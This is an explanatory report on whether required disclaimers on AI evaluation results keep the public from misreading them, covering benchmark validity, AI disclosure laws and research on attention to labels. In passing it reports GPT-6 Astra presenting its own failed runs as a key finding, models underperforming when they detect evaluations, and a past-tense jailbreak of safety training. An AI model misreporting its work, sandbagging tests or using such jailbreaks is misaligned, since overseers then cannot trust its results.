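# Do mandatory disclaimers on AI evaluation results prevent the public from misreading them?

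## What AI evaluations measure and what their caveats are for

An AI evaluation is a structured assessment of what an AI system can do, how safely it behaves, or whether it might be conscious. AI companies, research groups and public institutes publish the results, often with a statement about what those results do not show. Lawmakers increasingly require such statements. The requirement is based on the assumption that people who see a result's limits next to the result will not draw a stronger conclusion than it supports.

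In a typical evaluation, *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave leading AI models tasks that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the output on the same rubric they would apply to a human employee. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average.

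Hong and colleagues caution against concluding from the 65% score, as a hurried reader might, that AI now does about two thirds of the job. The models may have earned their points on the easier items, so the score does not necessarily put AI 65% of the way to automation, in time or in difficulty. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under study. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task in the evaluation if a human had handed it in. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

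The opposite conclusion, that AI can do none of this work, would also be wrong. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. A good caveat has to prevent the first conclusion without encouraging the second.

A *disclaimer* is a statement, attached to a claim or result, about what that claim or result does not show. A *caveat* is a disclaimer that the author adds voluntarily, as Epoch did. A *disclosure* is information that a rule requires someone to give, and a mandatory disclaimer is one kind. A *misreading* is a conclusion that the result does not support, even if the conclusion is true. If AI could do two thirds of Epoch's work, inferring this from the 65% would still be a misreading.

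### Why a score needs a caveat at all

Many evaluations are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) divides the typical benchmark into a test dataset, which pairs each input with the desired output, and a metric, which turns the model's successes and failures into a single number. That number is easy to rank and repeat, but it measures something narrower than the label people give it, such as "reasoning" or "safety", suggests.

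Psychologists faced this problem long ago with tests of personality, which nobody can observe directly. They say a test needs *construct validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, defines as measuring the phenomenon the test is intended to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarizes the review's findings: more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they measured or none at all, and slightly under half offered no argument or evidence that they measured it. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, a figure *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites in warning policymakers against treating benchmark results alone as assurance of safety or capability. If nobody has estimated how much a score varies between runs, nobody can write an informative disclaimer about whether a two-point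 lead means anything.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that a benchmark score can understate a system's real-world performance as easily as overstate it, depending on how the test environment differs from real conditions. A fixed disclaimer such as "real performance may be lower" would therefore sometimes mislead readers.

### Capability, safety and consciousness

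Capability evaluations measure what a system can do, and people typically overread them by assuming that success on test tasks means success at real work. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, covers 44 occupations. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes some of its tasks, including preparing a price quote from a spreadsheet as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer, and writing an email that answers a question about a government savings plan. These tasks are realistic, but each is only a piece of someone's work. OpenAI called GDPval an early step and pointed out that a model gets one attempt, so the test misses work in which someone builds up context or improves a draft. Axios reported an early result under a broader headline, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). In that result, experts rated the best model's output at least as good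 as a professional's 47.6% of the time, a score that later models have passed.

AI agents have scored much lower on whole projects. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses complete freelance commissions, from architectural plans to animated advertisements. Like GDPval, it counts how often the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The GDPval result came from different models but used a similar standard of success, so the choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety page also gives a reason for caution about time horizons, which the evaluation group METR uses to express capability as the length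 of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer.

Safety evaluations test what a system does or refuses to do, and readers can easily mistake "no failure found" for "safe". In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, or how it tends to behave, and judge that current methods measure neither reliably. Testers cannot anticipate every way a system might fail. For example, researchers have bypassed safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed during evaluations. Bengio and colleagues also describe language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models made errors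 such as giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than their counterparts, despite similar benchmark scores.

Even without these problems, a perfect score doesn't show that a model never fails. If a model passes all of 300 independent test prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million requests. That limit applies to real use only if the test prompts resemble the requests that users send.

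Readers can also misread safety results as more alarming than they are. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. "Could not rule out" describes the limits of the tests, and readers misread it if they conclude that the tests found such help.

The third kind of evaluation concerns consciousness or welfare, meaning whether a system might have experiences, or interests that matter morally. Here people tend to infer an inner life from a system's statements about itself. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) first tested whether instructing a model to engage in sustained self-reference is enough to elicit first-person reports of experience, against three matched control conditions. The only caveat in the title is the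 verb "report". Retelling it as "models have subjective experience under self-referential processing" turns a claim about what models say into a claim about what they experience.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to discount models' reports of their own experience. Models learn from human text, which is full of descriptions of experience. They also play characters, and can play one who claims to be conscious as well as one who denies it, which weakens their denials as much as their claims. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that the statements are excellent evidence of where they came from, though it limits the argument to systems with today's transformer architecture. Some experimental support comes from *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), which found that changing only the framing could shift what models reported about themselves, and advised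 scepticism towards claims such as "our AI reports being content".

### From the page to the reader's conclusion

Caveats help specialists interpret a number, and they may protect a publisher against complaints. They can do both even if nobody outside the field reads them. For a caveat to prevent a public misreading, several things have to happen in order.

The reader must first notice the disclaimer, which in Epoch's case means reading as far as the passage below the headline figure. The reader must then understand that a share of rubric items is not a share of working hours. When asked later how close AI is to doing such jobs, the reader must apply the caveat instead of just repeating "65%". Finally, the reader must include the caveat when giving the number to a colleague or in an article. Branford and Kraft list journalists among the people who rely on benchmark scores and pass them on,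 and observe that results circulate far beyond the conditions that produced them.

Losses at these steps multiply. Take some purely hypothetical numbers. Of 100 readers, 60 notice the disclaimer, half of those understand it, and half of those who understand it apply it:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15

The disclaimer helps 15 readers in 100, although no single step looks disastrous. If one retelling in three keeps the caveat, and readers of the retellings are lost at the same rate, it helps only 5 in 100 of them. Even if a bright red box got every original reader to notice the disclaimer, it would help only 25 in 100, because the other two steps would still lose three quarters of the readers.

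The 15% is an upper limit on the misreadings prevented, because some of those 15 readers would have understood the result correctly without the disclaimer. Each rate in the calculation also has to be measured among people who completed the previous step. A study that tells participants to read a disclaimer measures understanding in everyone, including people who would never have noticed it on their own, so multiplying its result by a noticing rate from another study gives only a rough estimate.

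### How to read the experiments

The most direct way to find out whether a disclaimer works is a *randomised experiment*. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and show both the same result, but only one group sees the disclaimer. With enough participants, the groups are alike in everything else, so if their conclusions differ by more than chance would produce, the disclaimer caused the difference.

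Any such difference is an estimate, and a *confidence interval* gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers computed a 95% interval in each of many studies, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An *effect size*, written d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores, which makes results on different scales comparable. A d of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large.

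In the study of framing and self-reports, for example, the reports of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 shifted by −0.38 on the study's scale under the full change of framing. The interval was plus or minus 0.30, so the true shift plausibly lies between −0.68 and −0.08. The effect size was 0.85 for GPT-5.1 and a very large 3.34 for Claude Opus 4.5.

In GPT-5.1's control condition, the shift was −0.08, plus or minus 0.40, which is not statistically significant. But the interval runs from −0.48 to +0.32, so it includes −0.38, the shift that counted as an effect in the main condition. The data are therefore compatible with no effect and also with one that matters. To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers need an *equivalence test*, in which they choose in advance the smallest effect they would care about and check whether the data exclude effects that large or larger. Without this test, a study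 that finds a disclaimer made no significant difference may have been too small to detect one.

A disclaimer can also appear to succeed by making people doubt every conclusion, including those the result supports. *Discrimination* is a reader's ability to accept the conclusions a result supports and reject those it does not, so researchers have to ask about both kinds to measure it. In a hypothetical study, for example, participants read about the Epoch result and judge whether the best models met most of the rubric on these tasks, which is true, and whether AI can do most of Epoch's work, which does not follow from the result.

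| Group (hypothetical) | Accept the supported statement | Accept the unsupported statement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Disclaimer A | 78% | 30% | 48 points |
| Disclaimer B | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

Both disclaimers halved misreading, but people learned something about the result only from disclaimer A, while disclaimer B just made them more suspicious. The two would have scored the same in a study that asked only about the unsupported statement.

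### Borrowing evidence from other fields

There is direct evidence on what AI evaluations measure, but very few experiments have tested how caveats on evaluation results affect readers. Most of what researchers know about the effects of disclaimers comes from consumer protection, health and finance, with some work on other kinds of AI labels.

Whether a disclaimer can fairly be compared with another kind of notice depends first on what each is meant to do. A cigarette warning tells smokers about a hazard, whereas a disclaimer qualifies a claim right beside it, often one the same publisher wants people to remember, which may well be harder. A notice that a fund's past returns do not guarantee future ones is a closer comparison, because it also limits what readers may infer from an attractive number. Even then, people paid to study a page in an experiment will notice more than people scrolling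 on a phone, and investors with savings at risk have a reason to read closely that most readers of AI news lack. A study that only compares differently worded disclaimers also cannot show whether having a disclaimer is better than having none.

Findings about whether people notice caveats probably carry over best to AI evaluations, since size, position and repetition should matter in much the same way whatever the text is about. Findings about how people apply caveats are less likely to carry over, because that depends partly on what people already believe, and many readers have firm expectations about AI results, hopeful or fearful, that they don't have when reading a vitamin label.

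## What the law requires to be said alongside AI test results

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the European Union, California or New York specifically requires a disclaimer on a published evaluation result. Lawmakers increasingly require disclosures about AI, but most of these are notices to people that they are dealing with a machine, or reports to a regulator on how a company tested its model. A company that publishes a benchmark score mostly decides what to print beside it, as long as the claim as a whole does not mislead.

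Three laws matter most here. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that takes effect in stages, covers products from hiring software to chatbots. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train the largest models. New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. Its publication duties, set out in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), begin on 1 January 2027. These texts are direct evidence of what companies must say, but not of how readers interpret it.

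| Provision | Who must speak | What they must convey | Who receives it | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Makers of chatbots; organisations that publish deepfakes or certain AI-written texts | That people are dealing with AI or its output | The public | Since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Makers of high-risk systems | Tested accuracy, and what may change it | Organisations that use the system | From December 2027 |
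| AI Act, Annex XI | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Evaluation results, and how they looked for limitations | Regulators, on request | Since August 2025 |
| SB 53 | The largest developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The public | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | The largest developers | Nearly the same as SB 53 | The public | From January 2027 |

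### Notices shown to users

Article 50 is the part of the AI Act that ordinary people are most likely to encounter. The text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless that is already obvious. Organisations must also label deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. The information must reach people "in a clear and distinguishable manner" by the time they first encounter the system or content. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the purpose is to help people make informed decisions and calibrate their trust. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

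Article 50 requires companies to inform people that they are talking to an AI, but lets the companies choose the wording. It does not mention accuracy or test results. A chatbot maker could comply by displaying "You are talking to an AI" directly below a banner advertising a record exam score, and Article 50 would not require any disclosure about the score. New York's rule on companion chatbots doesn't cover accuracy or test results either. According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human, and repeat this at intervals of no more than three hours.

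Lawmakers can prescribe the exact wording of a disclosure. New York requires shops that set individual prices by algorithm to display "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act contain no comparable sentence for test scores.

### Duties to document results and their limits

Article 13 comes closest in content to a mandatory disclaimer on a test result. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring and for deciding who gets public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the maker to supply instructions that give the level of accuracy against which it tested the system, the metrics it used, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the accuracy a user can expect. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people.

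Suppose a company sells software for sorting job applications, and in tests the software agrees with experienced recruiters 92% of the time. If the company knows that agreement is lower for applicants who trained abroad, it has to state that specific weakness in the instructions along with the 92%. But the instructions go to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, which here is the employer. Article 13 gives the applicant no right to see them.

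The public may still get some access through an EU database of high-risk systems. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, many makers must file their electronic instructions in this public database, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and migration. A journalist could look up the caveat there, but a reader who sees "92% accurate" in an advertisement would have to know that the database exists and search it.

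These requirements are not yet binding. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

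General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, have their own rules. Their makers must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. For models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable of causing large-scale harm, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* also requires a detailed description of how the company evaluated the model, covering criteria, metrics and "the methodology on the identification of limitations". That phrase requires a company to explain how it searched for limitations, but does not clearly require it to state what each result fails to show. The annex also does not specify whether it means limitations of the model or of the test.

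Companies that build products on such a model get separate documentation, which the Act intends to give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. But the minimum contents listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* are mainly matters such as the model's intended tasks and technical format, and do not include evaluation results.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further. Following it is optional, and companies can show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. Its safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), treats evaluations as integral throughout a model's life. Companies that sign the code send the AI Office a full report on each model with systemic risk. Under Measure 10.2, they also publish a summary with a high-level description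 of the results, but only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive material from this summary. So the public can see a safety result without the limits that the regulator saw in the full report.

The public sees more in California, where a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement before or when it releases a new model. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, and the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "catastrophic risk" is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Scores on office work or mathematics normally fall outside that definition,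 as do claims about consciousness.

SB 53 does not require developers to state the limitations of the results they publish. The developer of the model that passed all 300 test prompts could report "no failures in 300 prompts" without mentioning that the true failure rate could still be about 1%. The law does require developers to describe and justify any redactions, as far as secrecy allows, so readers can learn that something was removed from the report. But that rule does not cover a limitation the developer never wrote down.

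Some of the most informative results never reach the public. Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and SB 53 exempts these summaries from public records requests.

### Bans on misleading statements

A law can also leave caveats optional and punish claims that mislead without them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both forbid developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. If the developer in the example above announced that its model "poses no biological risk" based on 300 prompts, that claim would be much harder to defend than a report of the count alone.

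Both laws exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The California State Assembly lists that exemption among the amendments that softened SB 53, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

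A comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that such bans will lead companies to avoid public remarks about catastrophic risk, because any remark now carries legal danger. The good-faith exemption reduces that danger, and developers must still publish the required summaries. But cautious lawyers may well cut anything beyond the summaries, including frank discussion of what the tests missed, because it is optional.

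General consumer law applies to most other AI claims in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement leaves. Accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

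When a claim needs qualifying, the qualification must be "clear and conspicuous", meaning that ordinary consumers will notice and understand it. In *.com Disclosures* (2013), the FTC tells advertisers to consider how close the text is to the claim, how prominent it is, whether other parts of the page distract from it, and whether the language is plain. The FTC also says that a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot cure a false one. If a company advertised that its model "met 65% of the rubric on these office tasks", a prominent note that the rubric does not measure working time would qualify the claim. If it advertised that the model "does 65% of office work", the same note would contradict the claim, however prominent it was.

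SB 53 requires developers to "clearly and conspicuously publish" their reports but does not define the phrase. The FTC's similarly worded standard is about how easily people can find the qualification next to a claim, while SB 53's is about how easily they can find the report. A report linked prominently from a company's home page would probably satisfy SB 53 even if its only caveat were on page 140.

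The FTC applied the ban on deception to an AI test score in its 2025 case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's complaint, the underlying model was built to classify academic writing, and independent testing on general text found that it was right 53% of the time, little better than chance. Workado settled, and the final order forbids it from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless the claims are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them.

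The FTC objected to Workado presenting a figure for one kind of text as a figure for all kinds, which invited customers to misread it. The order requires Workado to have evidence for whatever it claims, and it does not depend on customers reading a disclaimer. The weakness of this approach is that the FTC acts case by case, after people have seen the claim. Its powers also suit consumer advertising better than tables in technical reports.

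State attorneys general have since applied similar reasoning to claims about the safety of a whole product. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The suits rely on state consumer protection laws, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Nagle (2026) describes them as coordinated in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety*. Florida had filed its own complaint in June.

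Arkansas has sued OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing that the chatbot had encouraged self-harm, fed delusions and given bad medical advice (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). The state wants $10,000 per violation and a court order to stop OpenAI testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that the company will keep improving them.

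The states did not need a disclaimer law to bring these claims. Their theory depends on a difference between what the company knew and what it told people, which an ordinary marketing sentence can create even without a published score. A general warning may not remove that difference. ChatGPT has for years displayed a warning that it can make mistakes, and the states sued anyway. How much such a warning counts in court will depend on everything else the company said.

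### Voluntary caveats, and whether to require them

Everything else is up to the publisher. OpenAI voluntarily pointed out that its GDPval benchmark gives a model only one attempt, and Epoch AI voluntarily explained what its 65% did not mean. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties on developers, not on independent research groups such as Epoch or newspapers that report its results. Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, which is the closest the law comes to recommending caveats.

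In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature says that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently, and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the law itself requires developers to cover certain topics without setting a common format or measure, so readers may be unable to compare two developers' summaries of similar tests.

A mandate could also keep developers from losing out to competitors by being candid. Two developers might each give testers only a week with a new model. One discloses this, while the other reports only that testers found no serious failures. The second model looks safer, although the evidence is the same. If both had to state how long testing lasted, the first developer's model would not look worse because of the disclosure.

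This works only if the rule requires specifics. If both companies could write "testing cannot identify every risk", readers would again be unable to tell a week from six months, and they would skip the sentence. Rules could instead require every publisher to answer the same questions about its own tests.

Nelson Mullins' article, published before New York had released the final RAISE text, contains both kinds of caveat. The law firm warned that its summary relied on the bill as it then stood and that details might change. Details did change, since the summary lists annual independent audits as a key requirement, while the final section on transparency requires developers to describe how they use third parties. The article ends with a standard disclaimer that its information may not apply in all situations and that nobody should act on it without specific legal advice. Readers could tell from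 the first warning which part of the article to distrust, but the closing disclaimer would fit almost any article the firm publishes and mainly protects the firm.

A serious objection to mandates is that they can give companies legal cover. A company that has printed the exact sentence a legislature prescribed can argue that it told consumers everything the legislature thought they needed. Lawmakers could write the statute so that compliance is no defence to a deception claim, but companies would then lose some of the certainty that makes fixed wording attractive. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) raises a different objection, arguing that transparency alone is insufficient. On that view, the danger a test result describes would remain even if the public understood the result perfectly.

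In the United States, a mandate must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws on this and other grounds. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state may require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in their advertising if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and does not unduly burden them. In October 2025, a federal district court relied on that standard to reject a retail group's challenge to New York's algorithmic pricing notice. A year earlier, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court sided with a social media company against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

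A required statement that "this result comes from 300 prompts written by the developer" looks much more like the pricing notice. "This test does not measure intelligence" is harder to defend as uncontroversial, because researchers disagree about what intelligence tests measure even in people. A required statement about whether a model is conscious would be harder still. A state can therefore most safely require facts about how the test was run, which leave readers to work out what the result does not show.

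## Whether readers notice a disclaimer

A disclaimer has to draw readers' eyes and then hold their attention long enough for them to read it. Michael Wogalter, a psychologist who studies warnings, described both steps at an event transcribed in the FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test Workshop* (2016). People are more likely to notice a disclaimer if it has large type and strong contrast, appears where they are already looking, and has little nearby competing for their attention. They are more likely to keep reading if the text is short and opens with its most important point. Wogalter's example of failure was the extension ladder, which carries about 700 words of warnings. One of the first is about keeping shoes clean, and a reader who finds that obvious may never reach the warning that the ladder can slip.

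Experiments on whether people notice disclaimers have mainly used advertising labels, privacy notices and security warnings, and more recently labels on AI-generated content. None of them used a disclaimer on an AI evaluation result.

### Position and size

The label on a paid article that looks like news is a close parallel, because it also qualifies something the publisher wants people to read. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a page containing such an article, with the label above the headline, in the middle of the text or at the end. Only 17 of them identified the article as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. The OECD's *Enhancing online disclosure effectiveness* (2022), a review of disclosure research, reports that 11% recognized it with the label in the middle,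 8% with it at the end and 2% with it at the top. If the three groups were about equal in size, those figures represent about nine people for the middle position and two for the top, so the size of the middle's advantage is very uncertain.

Wojdynski and Evans then repeated the test with an eye tracker. When the label was in the middle, 90% of people looked at it, compared with 60% when it was at the end and 40% when it was at the top. Readers may start at the headline and ignore whatever is above it, or they may notice a label in the middle because it interrupts their reading. But only 17% of participants in this second study recognised the article as an advertisement, even though at least 40% looked at the label in every position. Many evidently looked at the label but either did not take it in or did not understand it.

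These results fit poorly with the advice of the FTC's chairwoman, Edith Ramirez, who said at the 2016 workshop that labels on such articles should appear in front of the headline or above it. The middle position may be best only for running text, and most AI results reach the public as a chart. When Denmark's competition authority tested image advertisements, it found no significant difference between labels above and below the picture.

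More prominent labels also help readers recognize advertising. In a 707-person experiment described in the OECD review, larger type, stronger contrast and a box around the label doubled the share of people who recognized a paid article as advertising, from 5.5% to 11%. Recognition was much higher in a European Commission test of 9,631 people using a mock Twitter feed, because they answered while looking at the post instead of from memory. A larger red label there raised recognition of text advertisements from about 66% to 75%. The gain was 8 to 18 percentage points in countries where the label used a plain word such as "sponsored", and at most 5 points where it used a vaguer one such as "recommended".

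### Links, timing and competing content

Nearly all readers will miss a disclaimer placed behind a link. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020) found that, over a month, readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page loads. The rate was 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. Phone users may have been looking for quicker answers, so screen size may not fully explain the difference. Similarly, the OECD review cites a study in which one or two in every thousand online software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and those who opened it read only a small part.

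The timing of a disclaimer matters even when people see it. Rebecca Balebako gave people a quiz app with a privacy notice that appeared either before they downloaded the app or while they were using it. Those who saw the notice before downloading were significantly less likely to answer questions about it correctly, according to the FTC staff's workshop summary, *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016). In another privacy experiment, a 15-second delay between the notice and the decision it concerned removed the notice's effect. A caveat in a report's introduction may therefore have lost its effect by the time readers reach the score.

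Sound can make a disclaimer more or less effective. Evans found that parents were worse at recognising an online game as advertising when a notice was both written and spoken than when it was only written, perhaps because the voice competed with the game's sound. In a Danish test, however, children recognised advertising in a video better when the label came with a yellow introductory screen and a voice-over. In 1970 the FTC told television advertisers to play no other sound during a spoken disclosure. On that advice, the presenter of an AI launch video should pause to state the caveat, with no music or demonstration playing.

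Social media feeds are especially crowded. Hübner, Thalmann and Henseler (2025), in *Blending in or standing out?*, tracked the eyes of 152 people scrolling through an imitation Instagram feed of 29 posts, eight of them advertisements. They had 1 minute 50 seconds, so anyone who reached the end averaged less than four seconds per post. Some participants said afterwards that they had not noticed the "sponsored" labels until late. Those who looked at a label early often lost interest in the rest of the post. If readers treated disclaimers on AI evaluation results the same way, a disclaimer seen early would prevent some misreadings only because people skipped the result. The participants used a 24-inch monitor, so the experiment is weak evidence about reading on phones.

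Labels about AI use have similar problems. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, instructed 40 people in a laboratory to read a notice about the use of AI at the top of each news article. Even so, six of them (15%) later said they had missed or skipped it in at least one session. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the early brain response to a face was larger when the face had a label, but did not clearly differ between "AI-generated" and "human-made" labels. This suggests that a label can attract attention before its meaning makes any difference.

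### Repetition

People pay less attention to messages they have seen many times, an effect psychologists call *habituation*. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured this over days and weeks in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In their first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner once a day for five days and looked at computer security warnings while an eye tracker recorded where their gaze paused. The average number of pauses per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

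For the second experiment, the researchers built an app store and had 102 students use it on their own phones for three weeks. Each weekday, the students had to download and rank three apps, rejecting any that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as recording audio at any time. They first passed a quiz on which permissions these were. For some students, the permission warning always had the same design, while for others the design changed each time. Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% with the constant design and 76% with the changing one.

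In both groups, the permissions listed in the warning varied from app to app, so the students with the constant design became worse at noticing information that was new each time, apparently because the warning looked familiar. Changing the design prevented 21 points of the 32-point decline. The remaining 11 points may have another cause, such as students installing a risky app and seeing nothing bad happen.

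Vance and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment that tested this more directly. Researchers showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% of people noticed the change immediately.

These students saw warnings nearly five times a day. Most people see AI evaluation results much less often, so they should get used to the caveats on them more slowly. But habituation to one message can spread to others that look like it. The experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* showed that people who are used to routine notifications also pay less attention to security warnings, and that giving the two a different appearance or way of responding reduces the problem. Someone who sees "AI can make mistakes" under every chatbot reply might therefore skip a new and specific caveat in the same small grey type.

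Wogalter warned that standard formats lose attention as people get used to them, which is a difficulty for any law that prescribes a fixed sentence. However, the OECD review counts standard labels as effective, on the basis of a single study, because several labels for the same thing confuse people. As a compromise, a law could standardise where the caveat goes, so that people know where to look, and require its content to be specific to the result. A study of 626 people who each read three paid articles gives this some support. About 13% recognised all three as advertising when the label was "Advertisement", and about 26% did when it also named the advertiser. The researchers suggested that people are less likely to stop noticing a label if part of it changes, although the name may also have made the label easier to understand.

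### A study of AI disclaimers and the trouble with asking people

The most direct test of where to put an AI disclaimer is a small exploratory study, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026). Todkar asked 52 people to read short passages of advice about finance, medicine or AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, one in small type at the end, one in bold at the end, or a banner at the top. After each passage, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, which produced 378 ratings.

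| Disclaimer | Ratings | Average "influence" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 3.12 |
| Small type at the end | 99 | 3.23 |
| Bold type at the end | 86 | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 94 | 3.26 |

Todkar found no statistically significant effect of placement, but this means little because even people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 on average (first row of the table). They should have answered 1, "no influence at all". They may have been thinking of disclaimers on earlier passages, or choosing a middle value because the question made no sense. Whatever the reason, their answers show that a score of 3.40 for bold type cannot be taken as a measure of influence.

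The study could also have missed a real effect. If the ratings are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between bold type and no disclaimer runs from about −0.1 to +0.6 points. That interval is probably too narrow, because each person gave several ratings. Its upper end corresponds to an effect size of about 0.5, which is not negligible. Todkar had also removed a red border from the banner after a pilot because it was visually distracting, so the study did not test the most eye-catching version. The paper suggests that users have learned to ignore banners on AI content, but its evidence for this is that average influence was 3.11 with the banner and 3.12 without any disclaimer.

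Asking people whether they read something is hardly more reliable. Mariea Grubbs Hoy showed participants an advertisement for a prescription allergy medicine, and 80% said they had read at least half of the risk information. Eye tracking showed that most had not. Researchers at the FTC workshop rejected such self-reports as a measure of attention but found memory tests useful. Even a good memory score shows only that people noticed the text. In one experiment, 97.8% of people recalled a label that had no effect.

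### Where AI caveats usually appear

Many AI caveats are deep inside a *system card*, the technical report a company publishes with a new model. Wogalter advised against putting a disclosure many pages into a document, because people will not read that far. Unlike software licences, system cards attract journalists and specialists, so more than one or two readers in a thousand probably reach the caveats, but few of them will be members of the general public.

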